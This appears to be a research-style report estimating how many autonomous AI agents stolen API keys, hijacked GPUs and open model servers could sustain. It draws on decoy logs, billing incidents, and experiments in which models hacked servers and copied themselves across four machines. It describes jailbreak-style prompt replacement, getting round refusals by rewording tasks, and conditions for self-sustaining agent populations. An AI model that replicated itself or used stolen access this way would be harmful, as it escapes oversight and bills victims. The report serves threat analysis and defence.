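Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, set up decoys that looked like unprotected model servers and gateways. In spring 2026 three people, apparently unconnected, tried to run agents on them. They could do this without breaking in, by entering the decoy's address in the agent's settings as the place to send requests.

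On 20 March, one of them sent a decoy the full instructions for Strix, an autonomous agent that tests websites for security flaws. The prompt was 140,000 characters, or about 35,000 tokens. It included instructions never to ask for permission and to expect at least 2,000 steps. A later message named a French auction site as the target. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was watching and steering. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.

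The main motive may have been to avoid being shut down or traced, rather than to save money. A provider might notice the prompts and close a paid account, and the payment could help investigators find its owner. Using a stranger's server running an open-weight model avoids both problems. At the busy agent's average cost per call, 2,000 steps would cost about $109 on Fable 5.2 and $2 on Haiku 5.5, which is little for anyone who expects to profit from breaking into an auction site.

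The other two attempts didn't get as far. One person checked which models a decoy server offered, then sent it the definitions of 150 hacking tools from a kit called HexStrike AI, but gave it no target. The other connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a decoy gateway and replaced its normal instructions with ones that set up a false role, claimed full legal authority and told the model not to give warnings about reverse engineering. All 18 requests contained only test messages such as "hello". The agent also accidentally sent its user's GitHub name, which led Zenity to the person probably responsible.

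Zenity could reconstruct all this from the requests alone, because the owner of a borrowed server sees everything the agent sends to it. *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from SANS ISC, a group that monitors internet attacks, describes a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering free models. In August 2026 the decoy received a real coding session, including file contents and the names of the folders in use.

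The decoy didn't send back any instructions to run tools, but a hostile server could have. An agent acts on whatever its model returns, so the owner of a borrowed server could mislead the agent, make it reveal its other keys or tell it to stop. An unsupervised agent that used any free model it found would take this risk each time. Defenders could interfere with such agents in the same way, an option they don't have when the agent uses a legitimate provider.

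Agents that run on stolen keys are harder to document than those that run on open servers. The best evidence is the autonomous hacking tool mentioned earlier, which criminals were selling by October 2026. Zenity Labs also cites the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Claude did much of the work. That campaign is good evidence that an agent can carry out an intrusion, but not that anyone has run such an agent at a victim's expense.

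### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account, which begins in June and includes one step that used one of the company's AI tools.

In September the hackers infected an engineer's computer by inviting him to a fake job interview and giving him a test assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two colleagues' computers. One of those computers held a credential for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used the credential to run a malicious script, and within minutes cryptocurrency was leaving Binance's wallets.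 Nothing stopped the theft in progress, but by 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Commentators disagreed about how much AI contributed to the hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. He said the hackers otherwise used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and that "None of it required a model." Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, but his interpretation fits Binance's account well.

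In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who let AI write their code. The claim is based on an incident in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. People download Homebrew for many reasons, so the headline overstates the AI tool's role.

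A third view, held by security experts, is that North Korean groups themselves use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026). This is plausible, since Google says that language models have become essential to government-backed hackers for technical research and targeting. But a person can do that work with an ordinary chatbot, and doing so would leave few traces at Binance. In Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026), Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking", but he did so four days before Binance published its findings, so he could not have drawn on them.

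The tool the hackers used, the model it ran on and what they asked it to do are not publicly known, so it may not have been an agent. The cost of its tokens is negligible compared with $6.3 billion. The hackers seem to have valued the tool because it gave them access to other employees' computers, which a stolen API key alone would not have done. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the company saw the tool's permissions as part of the problem.

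### No known population of agents that sustains itself

A self-sustaining population would need agents that can, without human help, find new model access when they lose the old and start copies that can do the same. No documented case does this. People planned the Binance theft over months, and people steered or set up the agents that reached Zenity's decoys. The hacking tool on sale in October was a product for human buyers. Malware with a built-in key can't replace the key when the provider revokes it.

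Two cases contain pieces of such a system. QUIETVAULT uses the victim's model access to look for more credentials, some of which might open other model accounts. But it sends the credentials it finds to a person instead of using them to keep itself running. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes someone who accidentally sent a live Codex session through one of the company's sensors. The session revealed a scanner for finding unprotected gateways, along with some of the scanner's results. An agent could plausibly run such a scanner to find its own next model, though here a person was in charge.

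The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against small populations of these agents than against large ones. Decoys detect only agents that try to use them, and a few agents quietly sharing their hosts' accounts might look like the owners' own agents. Thousands would be easier to detect because they would probably send nearly the same instructions from many unrelated accounts, and at least some owners would question their bills.

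## How many agents stolen access can support, and for how long

Nobody has published a count of agents running on stolen access. A rough calculation suggests that stolen access could pay for anywhere from a handful to tens of thousands of agents, depending mostly on how much a thief can charge to each account before someone cuts off access.

### A simple model

Suppose thieves steal θ keys per hour, counting cloud credentials as keys. Each key works for L hours and allows s dollars of model use per hour, and an agent-hour costs c dollars. The average number of agents that the stolen keys can support is:

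*N = θ × L × s ÷ c*

Here θ × L is the number of stolen keys working at any one time, and s ÷ c is the number of agents each key can pay for. The model is only illustrative and assumes that thieves find keys at a steady rate, use each one fully and spend everything on agents.

Many accounts have a spending cap, or an owner who acts once the bill gets large enough. If a key stops working when its total charges reach B dollars, it lasts B ÷ s hours. Substituting this for L removes s from the formula:

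*N = θ × B ÷ c*

A thief who uses up a key's spending limit twice as fast can run twice as many agents, but only for half as long. The limit therefore caps the average number of agents, however quickly the thief spends. If thieves steal one key a day, each key allows $1,000 of use, and an agent-hour costs $1, they can support about 42 agents on average, because $1,000 a day is about $42 an hour.

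### A brief peak and a lasting population

The victim of the most expensive theft described earlier lost nearly $1 million in under eight hours. At an assumed $5 per agent-hour, a little less than the busy agent costs on Claude Fable 5.2, $1 million buys 200,000 agent-hours, enough to run 25,000 agents for eight hours or about 23 for a year. With Haiku 5.5, the same money would run about 900 busy agents for a year, or 14,000 agents that mostly wait.

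The thief made 500,000 calls in eight hours, far fewer than 25,000 agents would make. At the busy agent's rate of 120 calls an hour, about 520 agents would produce that traffic. The money didn't support more agents because each call cost almost $2.

A brief peak could be enough for someone who wants to attack many targets in one night. But keeping 25,000 agents running at $5 an hour each would cost $3 million a day, so an operator would need three victims like this one every day.

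The average also does not show gaps in supply. If thieves steal one key a day at random times and each lasts 13 hours, they will have no working key about 58% of the time, however many agents each key can run. Spending each key's credit more slowly reduces the gaps. With ten agents on each $1,000 key, each costing $1 an hour, a key lasts 100 hours and the thieves are without one less than 2% of the time.

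### How many working keys leak

The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for passwords and keys. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. That is about 146 an hour, but θ must be far lower because most leaked keys don't work and some of these services provide web search or voice tools instead of language models.

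GitGuardian found that roughly a tenth of the secrets in several other collections worked. The share was 9% for secrets in MCP configuration files, 11% for the 33,185 secrets that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from nearly 7,000 machines, and 12–15% for secrets on code servers and software registries that their owners had left open to the internet.

For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched 10 million websites and found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 (17%) worked. Most of the others had probably worked until their owners replaced them. The share that worked was much lower, at 0.5%, in Fishbein's search of VirusTotal, described earlier.

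If 9–15% of the AI secrets on GitHub worked, thieves could have found 115,000–190,000 working ones in 2025, or about 310–520 a day. This probably overstates how much model access thieves could get from GitHub, since some of these secrets don't give access to a model. But thieves also take keys from private computers and use stolen cloud credentials.

### How soon thieves try them

Thieves usually find a leaked key before its owner does anything about it. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case. One thief looked up the account's usual spending, probably to judge what the account was worth. Thieves then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt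 failed because Entro had restricted the keys.

Thieves can try a stolen key within seconds of taking it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that gave out fake AWS credentials, each of which raised an alarm when used. Twice, a thief's program tried to call Amazon's cheapest text model with a credential it had taken about ten seconds earlier.

These delays are too short to affect the model much. Even a company that replaces leaked keys every night, which would be unusually careful, could leave a thief with access for most of a day.

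### Unused keys last for years, abused keys for days

A leaked key can keep working for years if nobody abuses it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. For secrets found in 2025, the figure was 77%. It seems that owners who don't replace a secret in the first year rarely do so later. These figures cover every kind of secret, including database passwords, and AI keys may not last as long.

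Demir and colleagues found that working keys on websites had been visible for an average of 12 months, though keys for OpenAI and cloud services had been visible for less time. After the researchers emailed the owners, half of the exposed keys disappeared from the websites within two weeks. A thief who had already copied a key could still use it unless it was revoked, and owners revoked only 26%.

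Heavy use shortens a key's life dramatically, because it produces a bill. Several victims have described how they found out, mostly on Google's developer forum:

- zanbezi, in *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, had an alert set at €80, but it arrived a few hours late. The charges had reached about €28,000 by the time the company reacted, and delayed reports later brought the total to €54,000.
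- A South Korean startup describes a similar loss in *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*.
- A startup with three developers in Mexico normally spent $180 a month, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, until someone used its key over two days in February 2026.
- Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, saw a budget alert the morning after the abuse began. More than half of the charges appeared while he was talking to Google's support staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.
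- The person who posted *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* had created a key during a training session and took about a month to notice the charges.

| Victim | Charges | Time | Average per hour | Agents this could run for a year at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Google's report | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | $125,000 | 114 |
| Startup in Mexico | $82,314 | Up to 2 days | At least $1,700 | 9 |
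| Startup in South Korea | $67,000 | 19 hours | $3,500 | 8 |
| zanbezi's company | €54,000 | 13 hours | €4,200 | 7 |
| Jesse Davies | $18,400 | Overnight | $1,500, if 12 hours | 2 |
| User with a training key | $6,909 | About a month | $9 | Fewer than 1 |

The hourly rates in the table vary by a factor of more than 13,000, but the total charges vary by a factor of only about 145. Thefts with higher hourly rates tended to end sooner, so total charges are a better basis for an estimate than separate guesses at hourly rate and duration.

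These are unusually bad cases, since people rarely write to a forum or a newspaper about a $20 loss. They also don't show who used the keys, and some of the traffic may have come from chat users or image generators rather than agents. MSSP Alert, a news site for security providers, reports that Sysdig saw 80,000 calls in three hours in July 2024, at a cost of $24,000–30,000. That report is doubtful because Sysdig's own account, discussed earlier, gives a smaller number for its largest burst.

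Even deleting a key may not stop the charges immediately. Leon (2026) found in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that some of Google's servers accepted a deleted key for about 23 minutes. At the average rate in zanbezi's case, a thief could spend another €1,600 in that time. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as an urgent bug.

### Which number matters most

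The next table starts from the example of 42 agents and changes one input at a time. Keys range from one a week to the lower estimate for all of GitHub, which is more than any single group is likely to collect. Charges range from Google's lowest monthly cap to the $1 million case.

| Input | Low value | High value | Agents supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys stolen | 1 a week | 310 a day | 6 to 12,900 |
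| Charges before a key stops working | $250 | $1 million | 10 to 41,700 |
| Cost of an agent-hour | $6.54 (busy, Fable 5.2) | $0.008 (waiting, Haiku 5.5) | 6 to about 5,000 |

The charges per key have the widest range, and a few very large thefts can dominate the average. Suppose a thief steals 100 keys, and 99 stop at $250 while one allows $1 million. The average is about $10,200 per key, and 98% of the money comes from a single victim. At one key a day and $1 per agent-hour, the formula gives 427 agents. But the thief could run only about ten agents on most days, and 125,000 for one eight-hour night. Accounts without effective caps, which often belong to large companies, therefore matter far more than the number of small leaks.

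The number of stolen keys is harder to estimate because no security company knows how many a typical group collects. If thieves used all of GitHub's 310–520 working AI secrets a day and spent $250 on each, they could support 3,200–5,400 agents at $1 an hour. If each agent cost as little as a busy one on Haiku 5.5, they could support roughly 26,000–44,000. They could support hundreds of thousands of agents that mostly wait, but only if they found every key and spent all the money on agents.

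An operator can't always choose the cheapest model, because a stolen key works only with the models its provider sells. Moving an agent between keys also loses the discount for cached input, which makes a busy hour five to eight times as expensive.

### Caps that arrive late or move

The special case assumes that the provider stops a key the moment its charges reach the cap. If billing data is d hours old, the thief can spend a further s × d dollars, and the formula becomes:

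*N = θ × (B + s × d) ÷ c*

A thief who spends quickly can exceed a spending cap before the billing system registers the charges. In reply to zanbezi, Logan Kilpatrick of Google pointed to the company's new $250 monthly cap. At the average rate of the €54,000 theft, the thief could have spent almost €700 during the ten-minute billing delay, which is more than the cap. The cap would still have limited the total to about €900.

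A provider may also raise the cap during a theft. Davies' account had a $2,000 limit, but Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier when spending passed $1,000, according to Tom's Hardware. The new limit was at least $20,000. Google eventually waived the charge. Raising limits as spending grows gives a thief the same increase as a growing business, unless the provider also checks how suddenly the spending rose.

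### Rate limits and slow theft

Rate limits cap s, so they reduce the peak, and the reduction can be large. When someone used the training-session key to send more than a billion requests, Google refused 99% of them. The remaining 1% cost about $9 an hour, which would pay for about 75 busy agents on a model as cheap as Haiku 5.5.

But slower spending can also delay discovery. That theft lasted about a month and cost far more than a $250 cap would have allowed. Without a cap, a strict rate limit could result in stolen access supporting fewer agents for longer.

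An operator could choose to spend slowly even without a rate limit. The waiting agent in the earlier cost example makes 96 model calls a day, while MSSP Alert reports that a single person can make 500 to 1,000 or more. On Haiku 5.5, the agent would add about $6 a month to the victim's bill, which a company could easily miss. If each key lasted a year, stealing one a day would eventually support 365 agents, one per key. In *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026), Auth0 also says that "low and slow" use might escape billing alerts, but it expects most thieves to spend as fast as they can because they fear losing access.

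### Competition for the same keys

Several thieves often find the same leaked key. hrbrmstr saw two separate operators test the decoy credentials, one for model access and the other apparently for sending email and text messages. If four thieves share a key that allows $1,000 of usage, each gets an average of $250. The key still supports the same total number of agents, but each thief can run, on average, only a quarter of the number the formula gives.

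Competition also makes it risky to save a stolen key for later, because another thief may use it up or spend so much that the owner revokes it. A population of agents that spends slowly would be safest using keys that no other thief has, such as those taken from private computers.

Most stolen access may not be used to run agents, since nearly all the content Sysdig read in 2024 was role-play. If only 5% of the stolen spending went to agents, it would support two agents rather than the 42 in the example. The share going to agents has probably grown since 2024, but nobody has measured it.

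### Sweeps that stop many keys at once

The model treats each key as if it stops working independently of the others, but a provider can disable thousands of keys on the same day. Google's older keys are an example. Customers often put them in public web pages to identify a project, for instance to show a map. If a customer later turned on Gemini in the same project, the old key could be used to call Gemini at the customer's expense, as the security company Truffle Security had warned, so many keys that had been harmless for years became worth stealing.

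Google then told customers to restrict all such keys to particular services by 19 June 2026, according to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on behalf of a family tyre shop in Brazil. The shop received a $14,000 bill nine days before the deadline.

If agents were spread evenly across the stolen keys in use, a sweep that disabled 80% of those keys would stop about 80% of the agents at once. The number of agents would then recover as thieves found new keys, which would take about as long as a key normally lasts. That could be a day, or a year if thieves use keys slowly. Sweeps therefore do the most damage to thieves who use keys slowly, whom billing alerts are likely to miss. Google's change probably did more lasting harm to thieves than a single sweep would, because it also reduced the supply of new keys.

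### When agents have to replace their own access

So far, people have supplied the keys. Qu and colleagues consider agents that keep themselves going, and give a condition for a group of them to persist:

*rate at which new instances start > rate at which others take instances down*

An instance is one running copy of the agent. In this scheme, agents reach this stage after learning to pay their own costs. They can then treat any one server as disposable, because the group survives as long as it replaces copies faster than companies or authorities remove them.

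For agents that depend on stolen access, starting a copy is easy and paying for it is the hard part. Suppose each agent finds g new keys per hour, and each key allows B dollars of use. The agents can cover their own costs only if:

*g × B > c*

At $1,000 per key and $1 per agent-hour, an agent would have to find more than one working key every 1,000 hours. With $250 keys, a busy agent on Fable 5.2 would need one every 38 hours, and one on Haiku 5.5 would need one every 2,000 hours. These rates could be harder to achieve than they look, because the agent would have to find keys that other thieves had not already used up, and a cheap model might be much worse at finding them. As agents multiplied, they would also compete with one another for keys. Their population would stop growing when they were using all the available keys, at *N = θ × B ÷ c*.

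Comparing the average rates at which agents start and stop can also make a group look safer than it is. If 1,000 agents share a key, losing it can stop them all at once, even if new copies had been starting twice as fast as old ones stopped. A group would therefore need several independent keys at all times.

Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sustaining agents. The model supports the claim about prevalence, since a lower cap reduces the population in proportion but never to zero. The claim about existence is less certain for small groups. If stolen access can support only half an agent on average, often none will be running, and once every agent in a group has stopped, the group stays inactive until a person restarts it.

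## Running open-weight models on compromised or exposed GPUs

An agent that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked machine needs no API key, so there is no key for a provider to revoke and no token bill that could reveal the agent. The machine's owner pays for the electricity. Hardware limits how many of these agents can run, because few machines have enough memory to hold the model.

Defenders can no longer stop a thousand hosts by closing one account, which was their fastest remedy. They have to find and clean each machine, as they would with a botnet, though a cloud company can shut down a server it rents out. Developers also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the sharing of model weights as irreversible.

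### How much memory a model needs

*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory*

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Anyone can compress the parameters to 4 bits each (quantisation), which cuts the total to 13.5 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Practical 4-bit formats also store scaling factors that help recover the original values, so the actual total is about 15–16 GB.

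Most of the working memory goes to the KV cache, which grows with the agent's history. Each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers per token:

*bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number*

A conventional model of about this size might have 64 layers and 1,024 numbers per list. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.26 MB. The waiting agent in the earlier cost example sends 20,000 tokens, which take up about 5 GB. The busy agent's history grows to 90,000 tokens, or about 24 GB, before the framework shortens it.

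| 27-billion-parameter model | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters alone | 54 GB | 15–16 GB |
| With a waiting agent's history | 59 GB | 20–21 GB |
| With a busy agent's longest history | 78 GB | 39–40 GB |

Some newer models store the full history in only some of their layers, so they need much less working memory than this. An operator can also shorten the history sooner, at the risk of removing something the agent needs.

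### Routers, home servers, gaming PCs and data-centre GPUs

The memory sizes in the next table are typical ones, apart from the router's, which is the low-end figure given earlier.

| Machine | Memory | 27B model at 16-bit | 27B model at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap router | 32 MB | No | No, it has about a 500th of what the parameters need |
| Home server without a GPU | 16–32 GB of system memory | No | With 32 GB, but very slowly |
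| Gaming PC | 8–16 GB on most graphics cards, 24–32 GB on the best | No | Only on the best cards |
| Data-centre GPU (A100) | 80 GB | Yes | Yes, with room for several agents |

The home server is slow because it reads the parameters from ordinary system memory at about 50 GB a second. With a 4-bit model of this size, it writes about three tokens a second, so a 500-token reply takes nearly three minutes. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB, reads about 1.8 TB a second and could in theory write more than 100 tokens a second. A busy agent would fit on this card if the framework shortened the history when it reached around 60,000 tokens.

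Mixture-of-experts models make a GPU less necessary. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits it takes up about 20 GB of memory, so it fits on a home server with 32 GB, which could generate perhaps 30 tokens a second. Processing a long new prompt would still be slow, since that depends more on processing power than on memory speed. These speeds could be enough for an agent that makes a few short calls an hour.

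### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the fullest test of whether a model can break into a GPU server and set itself up there.

In most runs, the agent and its target ran in separate containers (isolated environments that behave much like separate computers) on one GPU server. The target hosted a web application with a security flaw. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt that named the target and told it to get in and install a copy of the model and the agent's program. They did not tell it what the flaw was or how to make the copy, and they gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

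The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easily exploited flaw and no web application firewall, intrusion detection or other defences. Each also stored login details for the whole machine where an intruder could reach them through the application, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. Every target had a suitable GPU.

| Model that did the work | Where it ran | Success when it didn't refuse | Success across all runs |
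|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's API | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's API | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time. Counting refusals as failures gives lower rates, which better describe what happens when someone simply asks. The headline rates are more relevant to a determined operator, because Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get around refusals, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training.

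The samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B, so the smaller model's lead may be due to chance. The two models also used different agent programs.

Claude Opus 4.6 can't copy itself, because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The new copy would have Qwen's abilities rather than Claude's. An operator could use a stolen Anthropic key to have Claude plant the first few copies, but those copies would spread at Qwen's much lower rate.

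Most of the open models' failures occurred at steps other than hacking. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but then usually lost track of the task when it handed the copying of its weights to a second agent. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 58% and nearly always transferred its weights, but often failed to start the model afterwards. Better agent software might fix much of this, since Air and colleagues used general-purpose programs and did not tune them.

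### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

A copy poses a greater risk if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this one step at a time, starting each new run from a copy made in an earlier run. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

The researchers then rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. It broke into the American server and installed itself there, and that copy did the same to the Finnish server. The Finnish copy then took over the server in India. Each target had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a step, and no human intervened. The researchers stopped it at the fourth machine, where the final copy was working and could have continued.

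One completed chain proves that this is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, fewer than 4% of chains would complete all three steps. The researchers had also arranged for each machine to find the next target under the same preset name, so no copy had to search for one.

The servers presumably also had fast connections. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would need 12 hours to send the model at 16-bit precision, and about three and a half hours at 4 bits. An agent can avoid the upload by having the new host download the model from Hugging Face, which some agents in the experiment did without anyone suggesting it.

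For a population of such agents to grow, each copy has to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If each attempt takes about an hour, this takes a little over three hours at a 33% success rate and about four days at 1%. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is long enough for about 240 attempts. A success rate of half a percent could therefore be enough if each copy had that many GPU servers to try.

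Air and colleagues say that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test whether their agents could search for targets, and they note that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs.

### Copying without breaking in

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested only the copying. The researchers gave agents the passkey to a service that allocated a new container with an 80 GB GPU. An agent had to use the passkey, transfer its weights and program, install software they had deliberately left out, and start a working copy.

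Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best, including Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming PC, succeeded three times.

Qwen3.6-27B managed only 33% a year later, but its task was harder because it also had to break into the target. Once it had control, it succeeded in 16 of 28 runs (57%), which could be the same rate as the earlier 70% given samples this small. Models from 2024 could already copy themselves to a machine they had been given access to. By 2026, some could also get that access themselves, at least on very weak targets.

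### One GPU for many hosts

A hijacked machine without a GPU can host an agent by using a model on another hijacked machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built and tested malware that works this way for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). When the malware takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines send prompts to that model and act on its responses. If one GPU host goes offline, they switch to another.

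The researchers released the malware 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network that imitated a company's. It had 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated IoT devices. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on one A100 GPU. On average, the malware copied itself to 20.4 of the machines. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but different copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

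Every machine had at least one known weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active protection, so the test doesn't measure how the malware would do in a defended network. In the main test, the five machines that counted as GPU hosts had no GPUs of their own, and the researchers supplied a pool of GPUs that ran the model for every copy. In a separate test with real GPUs, the malware installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining threats of this kind are no longer theoretical. Their experiments come close to showing this, but the malware never spread while relying entirely on captured GPUs.

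They also say that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. That is true in money, but every new host adds to the load on the captured GPUs. With *G* captured GPUs, each of which can serve *k* agents at once, the limit is:

*N = G × k*

The value of *k* depends heavily on what the agents do. If an RTX 5090 took ten seconds to handle one call from a waiting agent, it could handle 360 calls an hour, enough for 90 agents that each make four calls an hour. About 33,000 gaming PCs of this class could then serve the three million devices in the four botnets described at the start, if those devices could run the agent's program. The same card could run only one or two busy agents. A hijacked data-centre server would be far more useful to an operator, since the eight-GPU server in SemiAnalysis' benchmark ran 384 busy sessions at once.

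This arrangement brings back some of the centralization that local models were supposed to remove. A defender who finds the GPU host can see which machines send it prompts, and shutting it down stops all the agents that use it except those that have the address of another host.

### Model servers left open to the internet

Some owners leave their GPUs exposed, so agents can use them without breaking in. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the same computer by default, but it doesn't require a password. If the owner changes one setting to let other machines connect and adds no other protection, anyone on the internet can use it.

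SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported the study in January and put China's share at a little over 30%. The total overstates how many servers an agent could use at any one time, because SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 servers appeared repeatedly and accounted for three-quarters of all sightings.

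Later counts probably overstate the growth in open Ollama servers. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports that the same search of the scanning service Shodan found 1,139 of them in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising these servers but doubts that this explains a 22-fold rise. SentinelLABS' data suggest that better detection explains most of the rise. Its scans covered much of 2025 and found a stable core of 23,000 servers, so Shodan's September figure must have missed nearly all of them. The true number may have grown, but these figures don't show by how much.

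These scans show which models a server offers but not its hardware, so SentinelLABS infers from the models that the hardware is modest. The most common size was 8–14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and smaller models were nearly as common. Of the model formats it saw, 72% were 4-bit. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 8 GB plus working memory, so a mid-range gaming card or a PC with no GPU could run it. The servers were in homes and small offices as well as large cloud data centres.

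Most of these models would make poor agents. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, released mainly in 2024. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, no model with fewer than 14 billion parameters copied itself. Newer small models are much better, but an agent has to use whatever the owner has installed.

Nearly half the servers advertised "tool calling". In Ollama, this normally means that the model can write requests for tools in a format that a program can read. The program that sent the prompt then decides whether to carry them out. An outsider's agent has its own tools, so a model that can write these requests is enough for it. SentinelLABS treats the label as a sign that the servers themselves can run code and reach other systems, which may be true of some, but the label normally describes only the model.

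About 5,000 servers had these abilities and high availability, and were online 87% of the time on average. If each could run one busy agent, roughly 4,000 agents could run at once. Using the whole core of 23,000 servers would raise that number, but with weaker and less reliable models. Both estimates assume that a single operator finds every server and that nobody else is using them, which is unlikely because resellers look for the same servers.

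### Using an open server from elsewhere

An agent can use one of these servers without installing anything on it. The agent runs on its own host, sends its prompts to the open server and acts on the replies. The people who pointed hacking agents at Zenity's decoys in spring 2026 tried to do this. The agent's host can be as simple as one for an agent that uses any other remote model.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a longer case that followed in June, in which someone used a model on an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool, in sessions that totalled about 15 hours over three days. The model made the decisions at every stage. Sysdig, where Clark works, could watch the server and saw the developer add stages and rewrite old ones between runs.

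All the targets were private practice machines, so the developer attacked no one else's systems except the model server, which they used without permission. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose. The tool requested seven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server can't supply. The developer had apparently built it to work with paid models and switched to a free server to avoid the bill. Three of the four open-weight models on the list had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the switch made the tool much less capable.

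The owner of an open server would see higher usage but wouldn't receive an invoice for it, and an owner who left it open by mistake is unlikely to be watching it closely. Once the owner notices, they can end the access immediately by adding a password or firewall. An agent that relies on open servers therefore needs a list of them and a way to check which still work.

### What a gaming PC could run in late 2026

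In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that a single top gaming GPU could run models as capable as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

If the gap Epoch AI estimated was the same in December 2026, a gaming PC could then run a model about as good as the best of December 2025 to June 2026. Those include Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs. No open-weight model that Palisade tested came near that rate, but the newest of them were from the first half of 2026. On this one task, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and better than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which succeeded in 16% of runs. That lag is about as long as Epoch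 AI estimated, or slightly shorter.

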